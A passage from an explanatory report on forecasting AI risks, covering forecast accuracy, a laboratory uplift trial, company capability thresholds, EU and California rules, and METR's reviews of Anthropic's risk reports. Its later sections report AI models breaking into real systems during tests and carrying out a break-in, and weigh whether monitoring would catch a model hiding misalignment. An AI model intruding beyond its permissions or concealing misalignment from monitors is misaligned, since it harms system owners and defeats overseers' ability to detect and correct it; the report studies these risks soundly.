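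Keeping the writers and underwriters apart should help, because writers want a gripping story and underwriters who had no part in writing it can more easily dismiss it as improbable. But the underwriters still have to read the story, so its details may sway them as they would anyone else. The Atlanta exercise is also only a partial precedent, because insurers use their policies to work out how much a bomb would cost them but don't estimate how likely the bomb is.

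Criminals could also learn from published stories, and a misaligned AI could avoid the attacks that people had prepared for. Carpenter and colleagues therefore suggest keeping some stories private, though this would make it harder for outsiders to check the estimates. They also warn against imposing the strictest possible rules just because someone can imagine the end of the world.

### Preparing for many scenarios

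Governments often rank risks by likelihood and impact and prepare for those at the top. The UK's security assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and any expected to occur less than once in 100,000 years. Mengesha and colleagues argue that this approach excludes the kind of unfamiliar risk that advanced AI poses. They recommend capability-based planning, which defence planners have long used. A capability here is something a government can do, such as cutting off a model's access to computing power.

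Suppose a government can afford only one of two measures. A specialised measure would prevent 80% of the damage in one scenario and none in any other. A general measure would prevent 30% of the damage in every scenario. If all the scenarios are equally damaging, the specialised measure is better only if its scenario has more than a 37.5% chance of being the one that happens. A government that can't tell whether that chance is 2% or 20% should therefore choose the general measure.

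To find such measures, the researchers built a library of scenarios in four groups: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological threats, and cyberattacks. Within each group, they varied three yes-or-no features, giving eight combinations. For cyberattacks, the features were whether someone intends the harm, whether few or many actors have the AI, and whether the AI acts without human approval. The researchers aimed for variety and did not consider how likely each scenario was.

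They then rated government capabilities against each scenario, asking whether each capability would apply, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether anything could replace it. If a capability applied, they also scored its benefits and side effects on three-point scales. A government can use the ratings to find, for example, the capabilities that help in the most scenarios without serious side effects, or those that nothing else could replace in the worst scenarios.

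In a pilot, organising government institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under four of the five rules. The fifth rule counted only measures that could change the course of a crisis. Under that rule, organising institutions qualified in only 4% of scenarios, while containing AI systems already in use qualified in 32%. The agreement among the other four rules is less impressive than it looks, because they all required the same minimum score for effectiveness and so were bound to produce similar lists.

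The pilot was also small. The team members did the rating themselves and covered 13 of 65 capabilities, rating each at most twice. The full table would have 1,820 combinations of capability and scenario, and several experts would need to rate each one. Mengesha and colleagues treat their rankings as tentative and present the pilot as a demonstration of the method.

Ignoring likelihood doesn't entirely remove the forecasting problem. When every scenario counts equally, adding ten more cyberattack scenarios to the library makes defences against cyberattacks look more valuable, just as forecasting more cyberattacks would. Some preparations take so little effort that this hardly matters. For example, a government could decide now which agency would lead in each kind of AI crisis, and find out whom to call at the AI companies.

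## How accurate AI forecasts have been

Most of the AI forecasts old enough to be checked against what happened are about capabilities, and nearly all forecasters have recently underestimated progress there. Forecasts of harm that have been checked are much rarer, and their accuracy is mixed.

### The first 38 questions

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 172 questions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers scored the 38 that had answers by mid-2025. Their summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives the probability that participants had put on what AI went on to achieve:

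| AI outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a mathematics benchmark | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

Giving the correct outcome a low probability isn't always a mistake, since someone who thinks twenty scores equally likely will give each one only 5%. But all four results were better than participants had expected, which is hard to explain by chance. The four errors weren't entirely separate, though, because better language models were behind all of the results. A forecaster who missed that one trend would have done badly on every question.

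Over all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as energy and weapons, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it didn't beat trend extrapolation.

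The simple rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. That is a poor reason to trust them on catastrophes, because the no-change rule will always be right until the first catastrophe occurs.

Participants made the opposite mistake about climate technology and overestimated its progress, so they weren't simply sceptical about new technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median forecasts were 0.32 million and 0.60 million.

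*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment by the researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who collected forecasts of AI benchmark scores from 2021 to 2023. AI experts and superforecasters both put far too little probability on the scores that models achieved on the MATH benchmark. By the second year, machine learning researchers were better calibrated, but superforecasters' predictions were still too low.

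Older forecasts look more accurate than recent ones. In 2016, 352 AI researchers estimated when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as writing a high school essay. After ChatGPT's release, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged that overall they had got the pace "just right". Forecasters may therefore have started underestimating AI progress only fairly recently.

### Forecasts for 2025

Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Most found the survey through the social media posts and newsletter of AI Digest, which ran it. Half of the respondents expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every job better and more cheaply than people, so as a group they believed progress would be fast.

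| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench, machine learning research (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, real software problems | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, hacking puzzles | 35% | 62% | 82% |

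The median forecast was almost exactly right on two benchmarks, somewhat high on SWE-bench, somewhat low on OSWorld and 20 percentage points low on Cybench. The OSWorld error was nearly twice as large as the SWE-bench error in percentage points, but the two were about the same size in odds, which are a fairer measure near the top of the scale. The forecast odds were 1.7 times too high on SWE-bench, 1.8 times too low on OSWorld and 2.8 times too low on Cybench.

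Forecasters had some help with FrontierMath. OpenAI's o3 raised the best score from 2% to 24% around the time the survey opened, and the organisers later updated the figures they showed to respondents. Anyone who answered after the update had to predict a gain of only 17 points.

Cybench matters for risk forecasts because SaferAI uses it in its models of cybercrime. Some respondents ignored the existing trend and based their forecasts on how difficult the puzzles sounded. Others based theirs partly on the mistaken expectation that AI companies would keep quiet about high scores, since a model that is good at hacking would attract scrutiny.

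Respondents also badly underestimated AI companies' revenue. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true one was about $6.4 billion. Their forecast was 3.4 times the starting figure. The same multiple of the true figure would have been about $22 billion, so the outdated figure accounts for perhaps half of the error.

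### Forecasts for 2026

AI forecasts fell further behind actual progress in 2026. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with results. In 2025, Todd had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, a higher forecast than most. Models passed that score in 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026, a level Todd hadn't expected until about 2030.

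The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, LEAP, had similar trouble forecasting scores on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of very hard programming problems. According to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert in late 2025 predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% within a few weeks of the survey closing. A reader pointed out that this meant solving 5 problems out of 15, so luck on one or two problems could have changed the score a lot.

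The largest forecasting errors were in mathematics. Todd notes that in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to one of the Millennium Prize Problems, on the Navier-Stokes equations, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. Alexander reports that, as late as the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year.

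Company leaders are the main exception. Todd finds they were slightly too optimistic, and things they promised within six months tended to take six to 18 months. *AI 2027* also slightly overestimated the speed of progress, with measurable progress in July 2026 at about 75% of the scenario's pace. Todd chose which forecasts to include, so "almost everyone" isn't a measured share of all forecasters. But the errors come from several panels and surveys run by different people, and most of the errors are in the same direction.

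### Why the forecasts were too low

Todd blames two mistakes. The first was doubting that the faster AI progress of 2024 would last. Early in 2025 nobody could be sure that it would, so Todd often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the faster one.

Compromises like this can cause large errors when growth is exponential. Suppose a time horizon doubles every eight months on the old trend and every four months on the new one. After two years it will have grown 8-fold on the old trend or 64-fold on the new one. Averaging the number of doublings gives four and a half, or about 23-fold growth, which is nearly three times too low if the new trend holds. That would still have been a sensible central guess for someone who thought both trends equally likely, but giving a range too narrow to include the fast trend would have been a mistake.

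In spring 2026, experts were still forecasting slower progress than the trend implied. When LEAP's survey opened in April, the best 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, a doubling every seven months. But the median date for reaching eight hours was 2030. Even if that meant the start of 2030, going from 3.4 hours to eight would imply a doubling every 29 months.

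Medians from two questions don't have to fit together exactly, but that probably doesn't explain a fourfold slowdown. The experts seem to have expected the trend to continue for eight months and then slow sharply. METR published a measurement of 3 hours 6 minutes on May 8, before the survey had closed.

Todd also misread logarithmic progress as linear. On a test where models score very low, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, but Todd had been treating it more like going from 10% to 12%.

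Using the right scale doesn't solve everything, as FrontierMath shows. Imagine a forecaster at the end of 2025, when the best score was about 41%, trying to predict September 2026:

- Starting from the 2% of a year earlier, adding percentage points at the same rate gives 70%. Extending the log-odds gives 91%, close to the actual 94%.
- Starting from the 24% that o3 scored soon afterwards, percentage points give 53% and log-odds 55%.

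The choice of starting point mattered at least as much as the choice of scale, and that starting point looks obviously right only in hindsight.

The forecasters who expected the fastest progress have sometimes overshot, as the survey's respondents did on SWE-bench and *AI 2027* did on its overall pace. Todd's forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may also be too high. Raising every forecast of AI progress could therefore make an AI executive's forecasts worse, even though it would help a typical superforecaster.

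### Novices in the laboratory

The best-documented test of a forecast related to harm is Active Site's trial of novices doing laboratory work, which measured uplift, a step on the way to harm. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 153 participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, working alone on tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. Everyone could search the internet, and about half could also use the leading AI models with the safety filters switched off.

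Before the results came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists what share of each group in the trial would complete all three core tasks. Its designers had also made assumptions to work out how many people to recruit.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
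| All 77 forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Trial's designers | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 |
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| **Result** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** | **0.8** |

Every group of forecasters expected novices with AI to do much better than they did. At a success rate of 27%, about 21 people in the AI group would have finished the core tasks. Only four did, compared with five in the other group.

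It is less clear whether forecasters also overestimated how much AI multiplies a novice's chances of success. There were only nine successes in total, so the 95% confidence interval for the ratio is wide, from 0.24 to 2.62, and includes the doubling that most forecasters expected. Hong and colleagues later pooled the data from all the tasks and estimated a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. By that standard, the virologists, whose forecasts of the success rates were the least accurate, came closest on the ratio and may have judged AI's contribution quite well.

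AI helped with parts of the work. The AI group had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and successfully grew cells about six days sooner. Assembling DNA went worse, because the models often suggested wrong sequences and materials. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, which makes sense for skills that are easier to copy from a video than from a written answer.

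AI had appeared to help more in tests done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Someone who expected a similar gain in laboratory work would have made roughly the same mistake as the forecasters.

The trial may also understate how much AI can help a determined person. In a post for METR (2026), one of the researchers behind it suggests that many participants may have been slow to learn to use AI well, and notes that 40% of those with access never uploaded an image. The trial didn't cover experts, or teams trying to design something new. It was also soon out of date, because four new frontier models came out while it was running.

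When 65 of the forecasters answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They expected 7% of novices with AI to succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Similar forecasts of slow progress have been inaccurate elsewhere, so the trial is well worth repeating.

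### Biological risk levels, jobs and deepfakes

In biology, by contrast, respondents in Epoch AI's review underestimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its risk level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats from "medium" to "high" during 2025. They put it at 30%, and OpenAI did raise the level. Under OpenAI's rules at the time, a model could reach "high" by giving people with basic training meaningfully better help in creating such a threat. Many respondents had doubted that models would be able to do this.

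A single event that happened after respondents gave it a 30% chance is weak evidence of bad forecasting. The question was also about a company's risk level, which records the company's judgment about a hazard rather than actual harm. A company can make that judgment even if no novice has finished the work in a laboratory. The respondents did better on cybersecurity and on models acting autonomously, where they gave chances of 60% and 65% to risk-level increases, both of which happened. OpenAI dropped a fourth category, persuasion, so nobody could score that question.

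Forecasters have mostly been right about jobs so far. Todd writes that most of them expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and that none has appeared. Warnings of sudden mass unemployment would have scored badly over this period, but that is weak evidence about what will happen by 2030.

A smaller effect on one group of workers might also not show up in the national figures. At 15 top technology companies, the share of new hires with a year's experience or less has fallen to 7%, from 15% in 2019 and 2023. In late 2025, LEAP's median expert expected it to stay near 7% through 2040. Some panellists attributed the fall to AI and others to the wider economy. The 2026 figure will show whether they predicted the share correctly, but not what caused the fall.

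Forecasters overestimated how worried people would be about technology. Respondents to the 2025 survey expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did. Some who forecast more than 5% expected job losses and fears about AI safety to cause alarm. Epoch AI suspects that many respondents just picked a round number.

Forecasts about election deepfakes are harder to score. The prediction that deepfakes will flood an election is easy to satisfy because people always make a few. Predicting that they will decide the election is nearly impossible to check. A useful forecast would have to specify how many votes the fakes would change, but ballots don't record why people voted. Incident databases count the videos, but even one with a million viewers may have changed nobody's mind. The same lack of data makes Kokotajlo's 2021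 prediction about AI propaganda hard to score.

### Is there a general pattern?

These results are decent evidence that people have underestimated what AI will be able to do, at least on benchmarks since 2021. They don't establish a pattern of people overestimating the harm AI will soon cause, because the evidence for that comes mostly from one laboratory trial with only nine successes.

Even the forecasters' overestimate in the trial may not be specific to AI. Hong and colleagues cite research showing that forecasters tend to overestimate the effects of treatments in social science experiments. If that tendency explains the error, forecasters would also have overestimated the effect of a new kind of textbook.

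Another explanation, which fits the same cases about as well, is that forecasters underestimate progress where a better model can make a difference within weeks and overestimate it where it depends on slow physical work. They expected too little on benchmarks and revenue, and too much of laboratory novices, hydrogen plants and carbon-capture machines. If this explanation is right, they may well be underestimating harms that happen entirely on computers, such as fraud and hacking, but there are too few cases to tell. LEAP's forecasts of cybercrime losses will be a useful test, though losses can also rise for reasons unrelated to AI.

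No scored result directly tests forecasts of the gravest harms. Experts put the risk of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3% or 1.5% a year. A few years without one would be likely at either rate, so they would be little evidence for one figure over the other.

### Short-range accuracy and long-range risk

The Forecasting Research Institute tested whether the tournament's most accurate short-term forecasters also agreed about long-term risks, which would give some reason to trust their forecasts about extinction. It divided participants into four groups, from least to most accurate on the resolved questions. Accuracy had almost no correlation with participants' estimates of the risks by 2100, and none of the correlations was statistically significant.

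Epoch AI found something similar in the 2025 survey, where people who expected human-level machines by 2030 and people who expected them later were about equally accurate in their forecasts for the year. In the laboratory study, however, the 15 forecasters who predicted the trial best gave a lower risk of a major outbreak in 2028, at 0.18% against 0.3% for everyone. Because answers varied by a factor of 200, that difference among 15 people means very little.

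Part of the reason may be that the tests were weak. Most of the tournament's 38 resolved questions had nothing to do with AI, and skill at predicting the price of hydrogen may not carry over to predicting AI. More fundamentally, people who disagree about extinction can agree about the next few years. The sceptics and the worried experts in the 2023 adversarial collaboration differed mainly about what would happen after 2030, so events before then give little evidence about which group is right.

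More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the experts will have done much better on a question closely tied to long-range risk. If he doesn't, both groups will have been roughly right, and the comparison between them will change little.

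### Warnings that prevent what they predict

A forecast of harm can turn out wrong because people believed it. Suppose a cyberattack on a power grid has a 30% chance of happening if the government does nothing and a 5% chance if it strengthens the grid, and that the government acts only on forecasts above 10%. No published forecast can then be accurate, because any forecast above 10% lowers the risk to 5% and any other leaves it at 30%.

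If the response is more gradual, an accurate forecast exists but may not be the most useful one. Suppose the risk is again 30% without action, and every two percentage points in the published forecast lead to precautions that lower the risk by one point. Publishing 20% cuts the risk to 20%, so that forecast is accurate. Publishing 30% cuts the risk to 15%. That forecast is double the actual risk, but the public is safer. The accurate forecast doesn't get the best Brier score here either. The best average score comes from publishing 27.5%, when the actual risk would be about 16%.

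Warnings can lead people to take precautions that prevent the predicted harm, so a record of past warnings will tend to look more alarmist than the people who made them were. But anyone whose predicted disaster didn't happen can claim that the warning prevented it, whether or not it did. To believe that claim, we would want evidence that someone took precautions and that the precautions stopped something, such as a log of blocked attacks. The forecasts about the laboratory trial could hardly have affected its result, because the Forecasting Research Institute first heard about it in August 2025, the trial's final month.

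Conditional questions partly solve the problem of scoring warnings that lead to action. A forecaster can give a 30% chance of an attack if the government does nothing and a 5% chance if it strengthens the grid. If the government strengthens the grid and no attack follows, only the 5% forecast is scored, so the warning doesn't count as a mistake. But the 30% forecast is never tested, just as a prediction market refunds bets when their condition isn't met. Likewise, nobody could test both of the biosecurity experts' estimates, with and without safeguards, in the same year.

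For common harms, forecasters can test their predictions both with and without a precaution if some places take it and others don't. It is better to choose those places at random, because the ones that choose to act may be the ones in most danger. A government that can afford to protect only 50 of its 200 hospitals against ransomware could pick the 50 at random, ask for forecasts of the attack rate with and without protection, and score both forecasts a year later. This works because ransomware gangs attack hospitals separately, whereas a pandemic would reach all 200 and there would be no unprotected group to compare with.

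## How forecasts enter company decisions and law

Companies and governments usually have to decide on precautions long before anyone can check whether the forecasts behind them were accurate. Some decide in advance what would make them act. An AI developer may set a capability threshold, promising to apply a particular safeguard once a model can do a particular thing. Regulators and companies can also set a risk threshold, which is a limit on expected harm like those aviation authorities set for aircraft.

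### A $50 million safeguard

The basic calculation is the same for any precaution:

expected saving = cut in yearly probability × size of the loss

Suppose an AI company can spend $50 million a year on a safeguard against a disaster that would cost $10 billion. If the safeguard cuts the yearly probability from 1.5% to 0.5%, the expected saving is $100 million, and the safeguard is worth buying. If it cuts the probability from 0.3% to 0.1%, the expected saving is only $20 million, and the company should spend the money elsewhere.

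The safeguard removes two-thirds of the risk in both cases, about what biosecurity experts expected from protecting models against jailbreaks and screening DNA orders. Whether it is worth its cost also depends on the starting risk. To pay for itself, it has to cut the probability by at least 0.5 percentage points, which requires a starting risk of at least 0.75%. The experts estimated the probability of an epidemic in 2028 at 0.3% overall and 1.5% if AI matched top virologists, so the safeguard would pay for itself only at the higher estimate.

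A company that thinks the two cases equally likely should buy the safeguard, because the average saving is $60 million. It should also be willing to pay up to $15 million to find out which case is true, because half the time the answer would keep it from wasting $30 million.

The company may not bear the whole loss, though. If courts would make it pay only $1 billion of the $10 billion, even the larger cut saves it just $10 million, so it will turn down a safeguard that would save the public $100 million. A law could change that decision when a better forecast wouldn't.

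### What a capability threshold needs

Sixteen AI developers signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and many have since published frameworks built on capability thresholds. OpenAI's 2025 framework, for example, requires safeguards before release for models that reach the "high" level, and during development as well for models that reach the "critical" level. In August 2026, OpenAI paused parts of the development of its Astra model after internal tests showed that it had crossed the critical level for cybersecurity, according to X-Risk Daily's newsletter *X-Risk Weekly* (2026).

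The main attraction of capability thresholds is that OpenAI only had to measure what Astra could do, not estimate how much money criminals might steal with it. But whoever chose the threshold still had to forecast that a model with this ability would be dangerous without the safeguard. That forecast can be wrong. AI matched top virologists on a written test in April 2025, yet novices with AI did no better than novices without it in the laboratory trial that summer. A threshold based on the written test would have triggered safeguards too early if the concern was novices, though perhaps not if it was trained biologists.

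A capability threshold also requires hard tests, because one clear success can show that a model has crossed the threshold, but showing that it hasn't requires tasks the model fails. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. It still concluded that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks. It based this conclusion partly on the trend in earlier models and a little information from Anthropic.

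The developer also needs to forecast when a model will cross the threshold, because safeguards take time to build. Suppose a safeguard takes six months to build and the threshold is a time horizon of 167 hours, or one working month. If horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow 3.2-fold in six months, so work has to start when the best model reaches 53 hours. If they double every seven months, the developer can wait until the best model reaches 92 hours.

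Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research is harder to measure than some others. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) quotes it as "a doubling of the pace of progress beyond pre-AI-acceleration rates". Applying it requires estimating how fast progress would have been without AI, which nobody can observe. In August 2026 Anthropic judged that it hadn't reached this threshold, but said it was less confident than before. METR's October estimate of the speed-up ranged from 1.3 to 3 times. METR's baseline differs from Anthropic's, but a range that wide can't establish whether a company has passed a twofold threshold.

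### Moving the threshold

Organisations normally set their criteria for acceptable risk before they analyse the risk, as Ziosi and colleagues describe. AI companies, however, keep revising theirs. Anthropic reworded its thresholds for automated research and for new biological and chemical weapons in 2026. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, finds the new research threshold acceptable but worries that the weapons threshold is too narrow, because it covers only whether AI can replace scarce human experts. He expects developers to change a threshold, or find a way to ignore it, if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act if a model is obviously dangerous but technically below the threshold.

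A company can have good reasons to revise a threshold. If a trial shows that an ability does not help novices in a laboratory, keeping expensive safeguards for it wastes money that could reduce other risks. But a company about to release a profitable model will find such reasons more convincing than it should. Mowshowitz would allow changes but hold them to a much higher standard, especially when a release is pending. Companies could set that standard by publishing, with each threshold, the evidence that would persuade them to raise it.

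A company can also change what it promises to do at the threshold. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode criticises the third version of Anthropic's safety policy for dropping unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when the company can't show that risks are under control. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends the change as necessary for flexibility and argues that a company at the frontier can raise standards across the industry. If he is right, stopping alone might achieve little, but without the commitment, a forecast of high risk no longer leads to any particular action.

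### What a risk threshold needs

European and American rules for large aircraft allow each type of catastrophic system failure no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Regulators derived this limit from the accident record. Serious accidents had been happening about once in a million hours, and aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them, or about one every ten million hours. Regulators assumed there were about 100 types of catastrophic system failure and divided that rate equally among them, which gave each a limit of about once in a billion hours.

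No manufacturer can test an aircraft for a billion hours, so engineers use fault trees, like those in the Reactor Safety Study, to calculate its failure rate from those of its parts. AI developers have no similar accident record, no complete list of the ways their systems can fail, and no obvious unit to replace the flight hour.

A risk threshold therefore needs much more from a forecast than a capability threshold does. It needs the probability and size of the harm, and a rule for handling uncertainty. Suppose a regulator set a limit of 20,000 deaths a year for AI-assisted bioterrorism. GovAI's reported estimate of 14,000 would be below the limit, but the 25,000 that comes from multiplying its central figures would be above it, as would the top of its range. The regulator would need to specify which of these numbers has to be below the limit.

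Developers can also use a risk threshold to set a capability threshold. They would use a risk model to find the benchmark score at which expected harm reaches the risk threshold, then check whether new AI models reach that score. This is much more practical than estimating expected harm again for every new AI model, but any error in the risk model carries over into the score they choose.

### The EU's Code of Practice

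The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as large-scale cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives them a way to show that they comply. The code covers modelling, estimation and forecasting separately.

For each systemic risk, a company that signs the Code has to build a risk model based on scenarios (Measure 3.3) and estimate the probability and severity of harm (Measure 3.4). The estimate can be a probability distribution, a matrix with entries like "unlikely" and "high impact", or a single word such as "moderate". The Code also lists trend forecasts and expert panels among the ways to gather information about a risk.

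The most specific forecasting requirement is in Measure 1.1. Companies divide each risk into tiers, usually by capability, and have to estimate when they will have a model above the highest tier they have reached so far. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and have to explain their assumptions. It will be clear within a few years how accurate these forecasts were, which makes them unusually valuable. Unfortunately, companies send the full documents to the EU's AI Office and have to publish a summary only where it helps to assess or reduce the risk.

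The Code calls for "state of the art" methods of risk modelling without saying which methods qualify, and Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on which do. SaferAI's simulations would presumably qualify, but it is much less clear whether a few meetings of a company's own staff would. The Code also lets companies decide how much risk is acceptable, so two companies could estimate the same probability of the same harm, and one could release its model while the other withheld its own.

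### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, focuses on disclosure. Companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework explaining how they set and assess thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Before releasing a new model, they must publish a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risk. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, by default every three months. The summaries of internal use matter because an internal model carried out most of the Hugging Face break-in.

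The law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must be of a listed kind, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. This definition is precise enough to forecast, and the LEAP panel answered a fairly similar question, though with a financial threshold 100 times as high.

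SB 53 sets no probability at which a risk becomes "material". A company that put a risk at 0.3% a year could call it immaterial, and a prosecutor could disagree. The law also doesn't require companies to estimate probabilities, use a particular method of risk modelling, or forecast when a model will cross a threshold.

Companies must follow the frameworks they publish, and can be fined up to $1 million per violation. A fine of that size is unlikely to sway a company deciding whether to spend $50 million on a safeguard, though the publicity might. The rule also gives companies a reason to promise little. Calvin complains that Anthropic wrote a second, weaker document, a "frontier compliance framework", with nothing binding about internal use. Amodei says this was also for flexibility.

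### The directive of June 12

Governments can also act without any published threshold. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to its Mythos and Fable models. According to a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department used an "is-informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company by notifying it directly. Mayer Brown calls the use of export controls on AI models unprecedented.

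The order covered foreigners living in the US, including Anthropic's own employees. Fortune (2026) reported that the company disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone late that Friday, presumably because it had no quick way to check each user's nationality. The department later let Anthropic release models to certain trusted partners. Digital Policy Alert (2026) records that the department ended the controls on June 30, after 18 days.

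The assessment behind the order is unclear. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026) reports that the government cited national security, but Anthropic said it received no specific details of the concern. The government hadn't released the order when lawyers examined it in Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). METR's evaluation of Mythos 5, published three days before the order, found a roughly on-trend advance in software research, which isn't an obvious reason to block foreign access.

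Officials may have had good intelligence they couldn't share, but they could still have said what kind of harm they feared and roughly how much the order would reduce it. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether 18 days of restrictions prevented anything, or whether the government lifted them because the danger had passed or because officials had overestimated it.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

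Anthropic publishes much more about its reasoning. Its 186-page *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the models the company had on July 15, including Model 2, an unreleased model that its staff used heavily. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low, up from "very low" in February. SiliconANGLE reports that the company raised the rating because of the cybersecurity incidents involving its models.

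The argument splits the risk into the chance that a model is misaligned in a certain way, the harm this would cause, and the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to stop. Much of the argument depends on the claim that the models are unlikely to be good at hiding what they do. If that is true, Anthropic's not having found severe misalignment is good evidence that there wasn't any.

The strength of the evidence depends on how much Anthropic's monitoring would catch. Suppose someone starts with a 10% chance that a model is severely misaligned, and monitoring finds nothing. The chance falls to 1.1% if monitoring would catch 90% of such cases, but only to 5.3% if it would catch half. These numbers are invented, but the lower detection rate is plausible because Anthropic's staff had missed for months that Claude had broken into real systems during tests.

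METR reviewed this part of the report in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or its training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

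A low risk rating that depends on a model's limited capability doesn't stay valid for long. The review came out three months after the date it covered, and at the current pace time horizons nearly double over that period. This rating has to be justified again for each new model, whereas one based on strong safeguards might carry over.

Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers say its feedback didn't change their conclusions.

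METR has repeatedly agreed with Anthropic's conclusions, but for different reasons. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's earlier claim that the risk from models automating research was very low. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR criticised for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on that evidence alone. It agreed because of its own tests, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating research in any key field since the model's release.

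In another review of the same model, Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) also gave some weight to several weeks of public use without a major incident. No such evidence exists for Model 2, because the public has never used it.

For the August report, METR got much more access to information about automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. These findings are compatible because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger. But if a company and its best-informed reviewer can't agree on whether a threshold has been crossed, that threshold is a poor trigger for action. METR adds that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers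 were also very uncertain how to read it.

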